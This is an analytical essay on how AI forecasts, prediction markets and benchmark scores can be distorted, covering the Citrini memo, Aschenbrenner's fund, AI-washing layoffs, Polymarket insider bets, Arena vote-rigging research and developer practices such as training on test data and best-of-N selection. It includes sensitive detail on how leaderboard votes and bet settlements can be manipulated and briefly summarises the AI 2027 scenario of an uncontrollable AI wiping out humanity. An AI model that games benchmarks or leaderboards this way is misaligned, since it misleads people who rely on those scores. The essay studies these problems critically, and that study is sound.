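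Citrini clearly did get attention, and potential customers were asking for its research by the end of Monday. It had about 119,000 subscribers that week and later around 225,000, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes' *אנליסט בהורמוז ותחזיות אימה*, which puts the price of a paid subscription at $125 a month. At that price, every thousand new paying readers would bring in $1.5 million a year. But nobody outside the firm can tell how much the AI memo earned, because Citrini doesn't publish its number of paying readers and it also drew a lot of attention in April by sending an analyst to the Strait of Hormuz. Giving away one report to sell others is an ordinary way to run a research business.

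Van Geelen said he wouldn't have made the post free if he had expected it to move shares. Paying readers who see a market-moving report first can also profit, by trading before everyone else does. This post was free and appeared on a Sunday, when the US stock market was closed, so the public had a night to read it before trading began.

Shah's position is harder to establish. He runs Littlebird, which makes the kind of AI assistant that the memo predicts will take over, and is managing partner of the investment firm Lotus Technology Management. eFinancialCareers said people might accuse him of "talking his book", meaning promoting views that raise the value of his own investments.

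Investment managers above a certain size must report some of their holdings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter. Blarkad's *Lotus Technology Management, LP*, a third-party copy of those filings, shows $180 million in 147 holdings at the end of 2025 and $27 million in 37 holdings at the end of March 2026. Lotus therefore sold most of its reported shares in the quarter when the memo appeared. It may have expected prices to fall, or its clients may have asked for their money back. The filings don't give the dates of sales within the quarter, and they leave out short positions. NDTV Profit has no statement about Lotus like the one about Citrini.

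A $10 million short position in the software fund would have earned about $480,000 by Monday's close. A trading gain for Shah is possible but unproven, because it isn't publicly established whether Lotus held a similar position. He said the market's reaction was larger than he had expected.

He also used the attention to argue for a policy. In a television interview reported in Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), he called on governments to tax windfall gains from AI and described a scenario in which companies cut 5% of white-collar workers within 18 months. Van Geelen said he wanted the memo to start a conversation that would prevent the crisis. By that account, he was hoping for a self-defeating forecast, one that would look wrong in 2028 because governments had acted on it and prevented the crisis.

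### An essay that became a hedge fund

In June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him over an alleged leak (he disputes its account), Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting rapid progress in AI. He then started a hedge fund with the same name, although he had never managed money before. According to the Chinese financial journalist 张, in *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*, he raised money on Wall Street on the strength of the essay, which makes the link between forecast and money much clearer than in Citrini's case.

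The fund borrowed heavily to buy shares in companies that make memory chips or run data centres, and it bet against software companies such as Adobe. These bets would make money if the forecast was right or if enough other investors came to believe it. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reported that some investors saw Aschenbrenner as "an AI oracle" and followed his trades closely. A fund with such a following can push up the price of its holdings just by disclosing them.

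On 24 July 2026, Aschenbrenner reported a gain of 439% for the first half of the year. He asked investors for new money by 1 August, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. AI shares were already falling, and within days his lenders demanded cash. Sen and Basil (2026) reported in *Ken Griffin’s Citadel unwinds over 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio* that the fund lost 67% in July and had to unwind most of a $16 billion share portfolio. The buyer was Citadel, a hedge fund whose founder, Ken Griffin, also owns the trading firm that had rebutted the Citrini memo.

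Even so, the fund was up 88.5% for the year through September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). Whether investors profited from the forecast depended heavily on when they bought in. An investment of $100 on 1 January was worth about $539 at the end of June and $189 at the end of September, while $100 invested at the start of July was worth $35 by the end of September.

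The fund's fame also hurt it. Aschenbrenner told investors in a letter that shares publicly associated with the fund had come under increasing selling pressure. Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’* quotes him comparing the result to a bank run. He partly blamed short sellers who had targeted the fund's holdings. If he's right, other traders profited from knowing what a famous forecaster owned and that he had bought it with borrowed money. But he had an interest in blaming someone else, and AI shares were falling generally.

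Aschenbrenner may simply have believed his essay and invested accordingly. He has said that almost all of his own wealth was in the fund, according to Protos' *Former FTX member Leopold Aschenbrenner’s $20B AI fund blows up* (2026). Companies have since built data centres and expanded chip supplies on an enormous scale, much as he expected, so the fund could have made its early gains because he was right. The essay seems to have helped him raise money, but nobody has shown that it raised the price of AI shares.

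### Developers who need investors

An AI company has a similar reason to say that powerful AI is close. Suppose investors expect a future system to be worth $1 trillion to its owner, and they discount future money at 15% a year. If the system is ten years away, it's worth about $247 billion today. If it's three years away, the same system is worth about $658 billion today, or 2.7 times as much.

Anthropic has a large stake in what people expect from AI. It filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026, and some investors then valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). That was about 22 times its annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, so investors were paying mainly for growth that hadn't happened yet. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the company's core business plan as "closing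 the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

It doesn't show that the forecast raised the price, because the same investors had valued Anthropic at roughly $2 trillion a week earlier and lowered their figure after the company disclosed some of its finances. It also doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated. A company that expects AI to speed up its own research should tell investors so, and the prospectus also warns that this could make Anthropic's models advance faster than its safety measures. But securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks, so the warning is weak evidence of candour. thezvi reads the prospectus as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

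Companies can also use short timelines in lobbying. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow the development of advanced models, but thezvi concludes that the company won't do so on its own. A rule that binds everyone would let a leading developer keep its lead, and a cynic could say that is why it wants the rule. But a developer that sincerely feared the technology would want the same rule, since stopping alone would achieve little if its rivals carried on, so you can't infer a developer's motive from the policy it supports. Comparing the dates that a company gives to investors, lawmakers and its own staff would reveal more, because a large discrepancy would mean that some of them are being misled.

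### Forecasts as a reason to race

Governments can respond to a short timeline by hurrying. Suppose a careful AI programme takes four years and a hurried one takes two and a half. A government that expects its rival to need five years can be careful and still finish first. If a published forecast leads it to expect three years instead, it has to hurry or come second. If both governments read that forecast and hurry, both finish in two and a half years, and the forecast turns out slightly too long, even though it was far too short when it was published.

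*Situational Awareness* argued that the United States must stay ahead of China. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is more ambivalent. In one of its two endings, fear of China leads an American company to press on with an AI system that it can't control, and the system wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and people survive. The group defended publishing the scenario by saying that they were trying to predict events, not recommend them, and that they wanted a public debate about how to reach a better outcome. They invited readers to argue with the scenario and offered prizes for alternatives.

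Readers may still take away only the race. In May 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In the scenario's first ending, that same reason for not stopping leads to disaster. But American politicians worried about Chinese technology long before *AI 2027*, and nothing in the interview suggests that reading it changed his mind.

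### The case that forecasts change very little

Forecasters may have less influence than this suggests. In *Powerless Predictions*, written a month after *AI 2027* appeared, Leicht argues that sophisticated AI forecasts have had almost no effect on policy work, even among the organisations closest to the forecasters. He lists several setbacks that those organisations could have foreseen. As AI became more valuable to the economy, governments lost interest in restricting it, and France steered an international summit away from safety. Safety advocates had tied themselves closely to one political party, and the other repealed President Biden's executive order on AI. Rules based on the computing power used to train a model became less precise as the technology changed, which contributed to the veto of a Californian safety bill.

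He thinks this is because many people make forecasts or draft policies, but almost nobody works out what the forecasts imply for political strategy. Some policy professionals told him that this work goes on in private. He doubts it, because he thinks their campaigns would have gone better if it did.

This is a serious objection to anyone who assumes that a widely read forecast must be powerful, but it's narrower than the essay's title suggests. Leicht shows that the forecasters' allies made poor use of the forecasts, but not what investors, rival governments or AI companies did with them. He even calls it a "well-justified suspicion" that such forecasts produce self-fulfilling prophecies, and he thinks they have reached outside readers with mixed results at best. His evidence is a list of political defeats, chosen in hindsight and ending in spring 2025, and it can't show what policy would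 have looked like if nobody had published the forecasts. People who fear that *AI 2027* fed a race also can't show what would have happened without it.

Leicht's remedy would give more people a stake in forecasts. He wants each policy organisation to bet on one narrow prediction, such as early mass unemployment, and to choose its allies, staff and public image to match. He accepts that an organisation that bets wrong could become nearly obsolete. But that risk would give its staff a strong reason to keep promoting the prediction after the evidence turns against it, as a fund manager might.

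### Job cuts blamed on AI

Employers can profit from other people's AI forecasts. A company that lays people off because of poor sales or overhiring can look modern rather than badly run if it says that AI will soon do their work. Critics call this AI-washing. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution calls the AI explanation a "very investor-friendly message" in PYMNTS's *AI Layoff News Sparks ‘AI Washing’ Worries*.

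The usual measure of job cuts linked to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find new work and counts announced job cuts. It has linked more than 180,000 cuts to AI since May 2023, about 112,000 of them in 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026). The count relies on the reasons employers give, so it measures how often they blame AI, which may be quite different from how often AI is responsible. AI's share of cuts can also be smaller than headlines suggest. In January 2026, AI accounted for 7% of 108,435 announced cuts, or about 7,600 jobs, according to AI Central's *AI-Washing* (2026).

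There is better evidence that many employers blame layoffs on AI too early. *The new corporate alibi* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the research firm Forrester found many companies announcing AI layoffs had no mature AI system ready to do the work. Forrester also predicted that companies would quietly reverse more than half of these layoffs, a prediction that people can eventually check. Mark Ma, in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), found no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and their companies' productivity. Amazon's management has talked a lot about AI agents, but Challenger's own chief revenue officer thought Amazon's 16,000 job cuts in January were due more to over-hiring and surplus layers of management.

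Managers may also cut jobs before their company's AI is ready because they sincerely expect it to take over the work. Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School says that employers are often describing AI they only anticipate, which makes the layoff a bet on a forecast. Many analysts think Amazon is laying people off to save money for AI investments. If so, AI is the reason for the layoffs, even though it hasn't taken over the jobs. Some workers may already be losing out to AI directly. AI Central cites a November 2025 Stanford study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among recent graduates in the jobs most exposed to AI, while researchers at Yale found no widespread displacement across the economy.

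Nobody has shown that a published forecast caused a particular company to cut jobs, or that investors pay more for a company that blames AI than for one that blames its sales. But an employer's claim that AI caused its layoffs is fairly easy to test. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast both say a layoff plan must name the work that AI changes. An outsider could then check whether software now does that work or the company has hired someone else to do it. Until people check, forecasters should be careful about treating the Challenger count as evidence that AI is destroying jobs. Employers can cite the resulting forecasts to justify the next round of cuts, which will raise the count again.

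## Can people who bet on AI results distort the forecasts and the scores?

Employers and fund managers profit from AI forecasts indirectly. On a prediction market, anyone can profit from them directly by buying a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 83 cents and you think the event has a 90% chance, you expect to gain 7 cents on each one you buy. People who think the chance is below 83% bet the other way. The price settles where the two sides balance, and readers treat a price of 83 cents as a forecast that the event has an 83% chance of happening.

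These forecasts are often accurate. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports that events priced near 40% on the prediction site Manifold have happened about 40% of the time. But a price means little if nobody has traded at it. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* (2026) lists 25 linked contracts on which model would top a leaderboard that day. The prices of the 13 models that people had traded add up to 101%, close to the 100% expected when only one can win. The other 12, mostly placeholders such as "Model C", had no trades, and each showed a 50% chance.

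There are three ways to abuse such a market:

- Trade to move the price, so that people who rely on the forecast believe something else.
- Trade on inside knowledge, such as a release date that only a company's staff know.
- Change the settlement source, the published figure that decides who gets paid.

Bettors who manipulate the market price make the forecast worse. Those who trade on inside information usually make it better, at the expense of whoever took the other side of the bet. Bettors who alter the score used to settle the bet can make the forecast look very accurate, but they also make that score less reliable for other people who use it.

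### Moving the price

Someone who pushes a contract's price away from what she thinks it is worth expects to lose money on the trade. If she thinks it is worth 50 cents and bids it up to 55, she expects to lose up to 5 cents on each one she buys. To come out ahead, she needs to gain more elsewhere, perhaps through shares she owns in a start-up whose investors follow the forecast. Politicians have often bet on themselves, hoping to look more likely to win.

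Until recently, most research suggested that attempts to distort market forecasts fail quickly. In 2006 Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested this in laboratory markets where some traders tried to distort the price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) recounts that the other traders expected slanted orders and discounted them, so prices stayed as accurate as before.

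*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a mathematical model in which other traders don't know which price the manipulator wants, but allow for the push they expect on average. Any push they don't foresee leaves contracts mispriced, so people can profit by finding out the truth. A manipulator can therefore make the price more accurate by giving other people a reason to do research. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) offers laboratory evidence against this view.

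Rasooly and Rozzi tried it on a much larger scale, and many of their markets were about AI. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they took 817 yes-or-no questions on Manifold and randomly bet yes, bet no or did nothing on each. Each bet immediately moved the price by 5 percentage points, opening a 10-point gap between the "yes" and "no" groups. The gap would have closed if other traders had fully corrected the prices, but it was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

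Shifting the prices was also very cheap. Manifold users bet with a currency that they could donate to charity but couldn't turn back into cash, and the experiment left out any market where the bet would have cost more than about $2. The average market had only 27 traders. In the week after the bet, traders undid 33% of the shift in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in the others. They undid 47% when the same question was also on Metaculus, another forecasting site, and 23% when it wasn't, though this difference is statistically weaker. Presumably, a second forecast gives traders something to go by besides the manipulated price.

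The effect of the bets also partly lasted when real money was at stake, which could make people correct prices more carefully. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, this time shifting prices by 4 points. They spent less than $16 per market on average. Prices moved back, possibly faster than before, but prices in the "yes" group stayed above those in the "no" group on every day they measured.

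The laboratory and Manifold results differ partly because traders can learn from a price. Laboratory traders who expect manipulation can allow for it. On Manifold, a small and plausible bet may have looked like a sign that somebody knew something. Rasooly and Rozzi represent this by giving the market price a weight λ in each trader's belief:

new belief = λ × price + (1 − λ) × old belief.

Suppose a trader believes an event has a 50% chance, and a manipulator raises the price to 55%. If λ = 0.4, she moves her estimate 40% of the way to the new price, to 52%, so she sees an error of 3 points instead of 5 and bets less against it. If λ = 1, she accepts the new price and doesn't bet against it. Even with λ = 0, where traders don't change their estimates, prices in a simulated market of 11 traders went only about 40% of the way back to their original level, because a few cautious traders with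 limited money couldn't fully outweigh the manipulator.

Earlier field experiments were also small or short. One consisted of 15 bets on two related markets, too few to detect a modest lasting effect. In another, the economist Colin Camerer bet on racehorses and cancelled his bets about 12 minutes later. Their effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes, but this is weak evidence about the effect of a bet that stays in place for two months.

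The two results are also compatible because a lasting shift in prices can do little harm to average accuracy. After 60 days, the manipulated prices were off by about 2.8 points in each direction. If the original prices were right, an error of that size adds 0.028², or about 0.0008, to the expected Brier penalty. A researcher who checks average accuracy would hardly notice it. But someone could spend $2 to move the price in a thinly traded market on when AI will reach some milestone, and a journalist could then quote that price.

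A manipulator can do damage even without moving the price. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) describes an experiment in which managers used market prices to make decisions. The managers underused the information in prices when manipulators were present. Suspecting manipulation also led them to choose worse policies, even when there was none.

### Betting on a release date

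In December 2025 a handful of accounts on Polymarket, a real-money betting site, bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to The Information. The bets added to suspicions that some accounts with good records of betting on OpenAI and Google belong to people who work at those companies.

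The trades don't show who owns the accounts, and an outsider could have followed rumours or got lucky. News stories leave out the accounts that picked the wrong date, so judging whether insiders are common requires looking at the losing bets as well.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) measures how often long shots won, defining them as bets of at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. Of 66,425 such bets on Polymarket, 14% won, but in markets on military matters, 52% won. The group says this doesn't prove insider trading, because traders can misjudge an event, as many did before Donald Trump's election victory in 2024. But the 52% still needs an explanation, because these bets should win at most 35% of the time if the prices are right.

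The group considers the risk highest where a few people decide on behalf of an institution, because many others then learn of the decision before the public does. An AI release fits that description, since engineers, testers, marketing staff and business partners may all know the date. But the 52% figure can't be applied to AI, because soldiers and diplomats have different secrets and different opportunities to trade on them.

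Narrow questions reward insiders most. In a sample of 56 markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen, a contract for a single day cost 10 cents on average, while one covering more than a week cost 43 cents. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet would earn about $9,000 on the single day and about $1,325 on the longer period. A site therefore gives an employee with inside information much more to gain when it asks whether something will happen "on 11 December" instead of "by the end of the quarter".

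An employee who can bring a launch forward to win a bet is more dangerous than one who only knows the launch date. Insider betting is harder to police when other traders copy it. Polymarket's trades are public, and some traders run bots that look for apparent insider bets and copy them, so the owner of a profitable account may have copied an insider without knowing one. More companies now make sure that their bans on trading shares with confidential information also cover prediction markets.

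### Changing the score that settles the bet

Polymarket also lets people bet on which AI model is best, and it settles those bets on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. A visitor enters a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores on a scale like the one for chess ratings. A model that leads another by d points should win a share

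1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their contests. With a 10-point lead, that is only about 51.4%, so the best models can be nearly level.

Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20?* gives the rules of one such contract. The contract pays according to Arena's overall text ranking at noon Eastern time, without the optional correction for writing style. If two models share a rank, the one with the higher unrounded score wins, and if those scores are also equal, the one whose name comes first alphabetically wins. By the time of the listing, 105 traders had exchanged about $8,000.

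The April contracts on Accrue's list used the score instead of the rank, with the same alphabetical tie-break but no mention of unrounded scores. Traders gave the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.6 a 95.4% chance and the plain version 0.8%. But a tie would have been enough for someone who had bet on the plain version to win, because its shorter name comes first alphabetically. Traders bet $67,000 in total, $40,000 of it on the favourite.

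Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being first at noon and its contract costs 20 cents. A bettor who buys 50,000 contracts pays $10,000 and receives $50,000 if the ranking flips in her favour. Without interference she expects to break even. If she can raise the model's chance to q by spending K on interference, her expected profit is

50,000q − 10,000 − K.

Each extra percentage point is worth $500 to her. If interference raises the chance from 20% to 50%, she profits as long as it costs less than $15,000. If Arena discards most of her false votes and the chance rises only to 25%, she profits only if it costs less than $2,500.

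She would probably struggle to place the bet, because a buyer on Polymarket takes the cheapest offers first and then has to pay more. If her 50,000 contracts cost 40 cents each on average, she spends $20,000. A 50% chance of winning makes them worth $25,000, which leaves at most $5,000 to spend on interference. Her original $10,000 stake is also more than the total traded on the June contract. If she bought 5,000 contracts at 20 cents instead, raising her chance of winning to 50% would justify spending at most $1,500. A small market is cheap to distort, but rigging its result can't earn much.

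That may change as prediction markets grow. Dai and colleagues report that monthly trading on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026. A developer also has more to gain than an ordinary bettor, because a high rank on Arena brings publicity. It has other ways to raise its rank too, such as testing several versions privately.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many false votes it would take to change a model's rank. The researchers added votes to a copy of about 1.7 million real ones, without touching the live site. They found that a few hundred could be enough to improve a model's rank. In one simulation, about 27,000 votes, less than 2% of the total, moved a model up 15 places. Earlier research had estimated that moving up a single place would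 take over 10,000 votes near the bottom of the ranking and over 20,000 near the top. The defences that Min and colleagues tested, such as flagging suspicious users and discarding unlikely votes, reduced the effect but didn't reliably remove it.

These numbers suggest that Arena's rankings can be manipulated, but they don't measure how hard it would be for a bettor to move a model into first place. The main simulations promoted models well below the top, and passing the leader may be much harder. Min and colleagues also told Arena about the problem in September 2024, so its defences may have improved.

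### The Bitcoin parallel

The best evidence that people will change the data that settles a bet to make money comes from bets on Bitcoin. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. The closing price was an average over several exchanges at a single instant, so someone who held the contract could try to win by buying or selling Bitcoin just before that instant.

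Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, before and after the launch. After the launch, net order flow in the last ten seconds of each window was about 50% larger. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the bet was nearly even and a small price change could decide it. In those close windows, about a quarter of the price change reversed within ten seconds, whereas a change caused by real news about Bitcoin would have lasted.

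They then labelled the tenth of windows with the largest late flow, about 1,600, as manipulated. When the late trading ran against a side that had a 90–100% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. Any large price move near the end will overturn some results, whether or not anyone intended it to, so the timing of the trades and the quick reversal are better evidence of manipulation.

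Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could also see who made money. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 together gained $8.2 million in the manipulated windows over two months and roughly broke even in the rest. Small traders lost $7.6 million in the same windows. But the study picked out those 821 wallets because they had made money. Their profits don't prove intent, and some of the owners may just have been lucky.

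The late trades seem to fit poorly with the innocent explanation that professional traders were buying Bitcoin to protect themselves against losses on contracts they had sold. Dai and colleagues point out that such traders would normally build up this protection during the window and would need hardly any once the result was almost certain. The late trades came in a burst, including in windows that seemed almost decided.

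The strongest evidence came in August 2026, when Polymarket began settling bets using an average price, soon calculated over the last 60 seconds. Pushing the price in the final ten seconds then moved the settlement price only a sixth as much as before. The surge in late Bitcoin trading largely vanished. The study identified 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows during the 79 days before the change, but only $8,000 over an equally long period afterwards. Traders selected because they won tend to do worse later, so the fall in profits exaggerates the effect of the change. The fall in late trading, however, doesn't depend on which wallets the researchers chose.

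An Arena contract has the same weakness, because it depends on one reading, at a known time, of a number that bettors can influence. Arena's scores combine votes from a long period, which reduces the effect of late manipulation much as averaging does for Bitcoin. A Bitcoin trader can also repeat a small gain far more often than someone who bets on a leaderboard, because a day has 288 five-minute windows. But a false vote keeps counting until Arena removes it, whereas the Bitcoin price partly recovers within seconds. The false vote could also mislead companies that choose a model by its rank and have never placed a bet.

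None of these studies documents anyone changing an AI leaderboard to win a bet. Min and colleagues simulated the votes, Dai and colleagues studied Bitcoin, and the suspicious OpenAI bets were about a release date. It could still have happened unnoticed, because false votes can look like ordinary ones and an outsider can't easily connect a voter on Arena with a wallet on Polymarket. Arena could look for the same pattern that exposed the Bitcoin traders by comparing the votes it receives just before a contract settles with those it receives at other times, and checking whether any surge favours a model close to first place.

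## How do developers raise a benchmark score without improving the model?

A bettor has to influence a leaderboard from outside, but a developer controls the model, its training data and usually the announcement of the result. Developers can raise a score in six main ways, listed here from the most direct to the least:

- Train the model on the test's own questions and answers.
- Train it on tasks that closely resemble the test.
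- Test many versions and publish only the highest score, which is called best-of-N selection.
- Run the model in an unusually favourable harness.
- Report the good results and leave out the bad ones.
- Gain influence over the benchmark, or see its questions before others do.

The first method has hardly any honest use, though it can happen by accident. Developers also use the other five in ordinary work, so you often need some detail to tell whether a particular case is gaming.

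### Training on the test, or on something close to it

Suppose a model could answer 60% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them. It gets the memorised ones right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. The extra 8 points disappear on a new test. A developer can train a model on test questions deliberately, but it also happens by accident, because training data includes web pages where people post benchmark questions and discuss the answers. Finding test questions in the training data therefore doesn't show that anyone meant to cheat.

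Developers can raise a benchmark score by training a model on thousands of questions similar to the benchmark's, even if they delete exact copies from the training data. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that critics suspect developers of doing this for the coding benchmark SWE-bench.

Arena should resist both methods, because its users keep asking new questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the site, then called Chatbot Arena, does resist them. It combined several sets of records covering 2 million battles (the site's name for its contests), 243 models and 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they could also see the questions users had put to those models. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January 2025, so a developer that had kept December's questions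 would already have had some of January's.

To test how much Arena data could help, researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps. One copy got no Arena data, while the others got 30% and 70% of their training examples from Arena battles. All three answered ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult English questions from Arena users, and GPT-4o judged their answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with the smaller share and 49.9% with the larger. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% in the same order, so the Arena data did not raise their MMLU scores.

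Singh and colleagues conclude that training on Arena data produces narrow gains that don't carry over to other tests. The MMLU result is weak evidence for this. Training on real users' questions may well make a model better at answering other people's questions too, and a multiple-choice test of knowledge would hardly show that improvement. A better check would use new open-ended questions from people who don't use the Arena.

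LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard differs from the Arena because it uses a fixed set of questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But a correlation between two tests can weaken once developers train for one of them, which was Goodhart's original point. The doubled win rate therefore shows that Arena data helps on Arena-like questions, but not how much it would raise a model's rank on the live leaderboard.

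### Publishing the best of many tries

Any benchmark score is partly luck. On the Arena, the luck comes from who happens to vote and what they ask. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance error. Singh and colleagues calculate that, for a model facing equally strong opponents, it is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 10 points after about 1,200 votes.

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model, each with a standard error of 10 points. Their scores are right on average, but the highest of the 27 will typically be about two standard errors above the average. A developer that publishes only that one reports a score about 20 points too high. In general, the expected excess is

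σ × E(N),

where σ is the standard error and E(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. E(N) is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for fifty, so most of the benefit comes from the first ten. Singh and colleagues use a simpler formula, σ√(2 ln N), which gives an upper limit. For 27 versions it comes to 26 points instead of 20.

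A model with a 20-point lead should win only about 53% of its contests against the lower-rated model. Few users would notice that difference, but it can easily decide which of two nearly equal models ranks first.

In March 2025 the researchers tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. If these are the usual 95% intervals, chance alone would put two identical models at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But the researchers' complaint still stands, because best-of-N selection exploits this kind of chance error. A developer free to publish only the second score would look 17 points better than one that had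 to publish the first.

They also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. The preprint describes these as the extremes of the scores the versions obtained, so a typical gap may be smaller.

### How many versions do developers test?

Arena removes private tests from the data it releases, so Singh and colleagues used a script to start 5,864 battles from January to March 2025 and ask the anonymous models who they were. Arena discards votes on battles in which a model reveals its identity, so this shouldn't have affected the rankings. They identified 27 unreleased model versions from Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, along with 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for questions about images. The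 start-up Reka had one private model, and academic labs had none.

These counts are approximate, because models sometimes misstate who made them and the researchers couldn't identify 14 of the private models. They also cover only three months, during which Meta had a big launch. And they don't measure how much each developer gained from its tries, because the scores of the discarded versions are secret.

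LMArena denies that it favoured anyone. It says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any provider may test as many versions as the system can handle. It also says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that Cohere had never tested privately before their experiment and learned about the practice only by asking. LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may test several versions. That suggests the existing policy was unclear, so smaller labs may not have known they could do this.

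Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Cohere sells models that compete with those of Meta, Google and OpenAI, and the researchers disclose that they began the study after noticing that the Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than rival models. LMArena needs people to trust its rankings and the big developers to keep supplying models. But the study also has authors from universities and research institutes such as Princeton, Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI, and much of the dispute is about arithmetic that anyone can check.

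### How large is the gain?

The preprint gives two different figures for the gain in its simulation. The gain is about 100 points for 10 versions in a summary box, but about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text and the appendix. These can't both come from the same simulation, because testing more versions never lowers the expected maximum. Under the formula above, the versions' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain, but only 27 to produce the second.

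The larger figure is probably left over from the first draft, since LMArena in its rebuttal criticizes an "original plot" with a gain of over 100 points. The NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives neither figure. LMArena's more basic objection is that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, so the simulation can't show how large the effect is on the real leaderboard. The objection seems correct for both figures.

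LMArena estimates that a developer can gain about 11 points by luck alone after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. For equally good versions, the formula with E(N) gives about 14 points, and the upper limit is about 18. The two sides therefore roughly agree on the gain from luck and disagree mainly about versions that differ in quality.

Suppose the true Arena scores of the 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error is again 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22.4 points, and the top-scoring version will typically be 45 points above the average. True differences account for 20²/(20² + 10²) = 80% of the variance in measured scores, so about 36 of those 45 points are real and 9 are luck.

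The developer has found a version that voters really do prefer, so Singh and colleagues go too far when they treat all 45 points as bias in their appendix. They also note that this bias never disappears, however many people vote. LMArena says that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But voters may prefer a version for reasons that have little to do with its usefulness. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, mentions bulleted lists and answers of a particular length. If the 27 versions differ mainly in these ways, the 36 points are a real lead on the Arena but have little value elsewhere. The unpublished scores and the models behind them would help settle this, but only the developers and LMArena have them.

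The part due to luck shrinks as people keep voting. If a model's score starts 20 points too high and the model then receives as many new votes as it had in testing, the excess falls to about 10 points. LMArena relies on this, and has said it will label some heavily tested models' scores provisional until enough new votes come in. But journalists and customers follow the scores most closely on launch day, when they are furthest off.

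LMArena also said in response to the study that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison points out that this doesn't solve the problem, because the developer can see all the scores before deciding which model to release. He would like the leaderboard to show how many versions a developer tested and what the unreleased ones scored.

Developers can do the same thing more easily with a benchmark they run themselves, by trying different prompts and scoring settings until the result looks good. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the same formula to the variation that such settings cause. In a sample of 4,676 Arena matches, picking the best of 27 tries added 32 to 56 points, depending on how the researchers set up the evaluation. The gain should be smaller on the live leaderboard, which has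 far more votes, but a small in-house benchmark doesn't have that protection.

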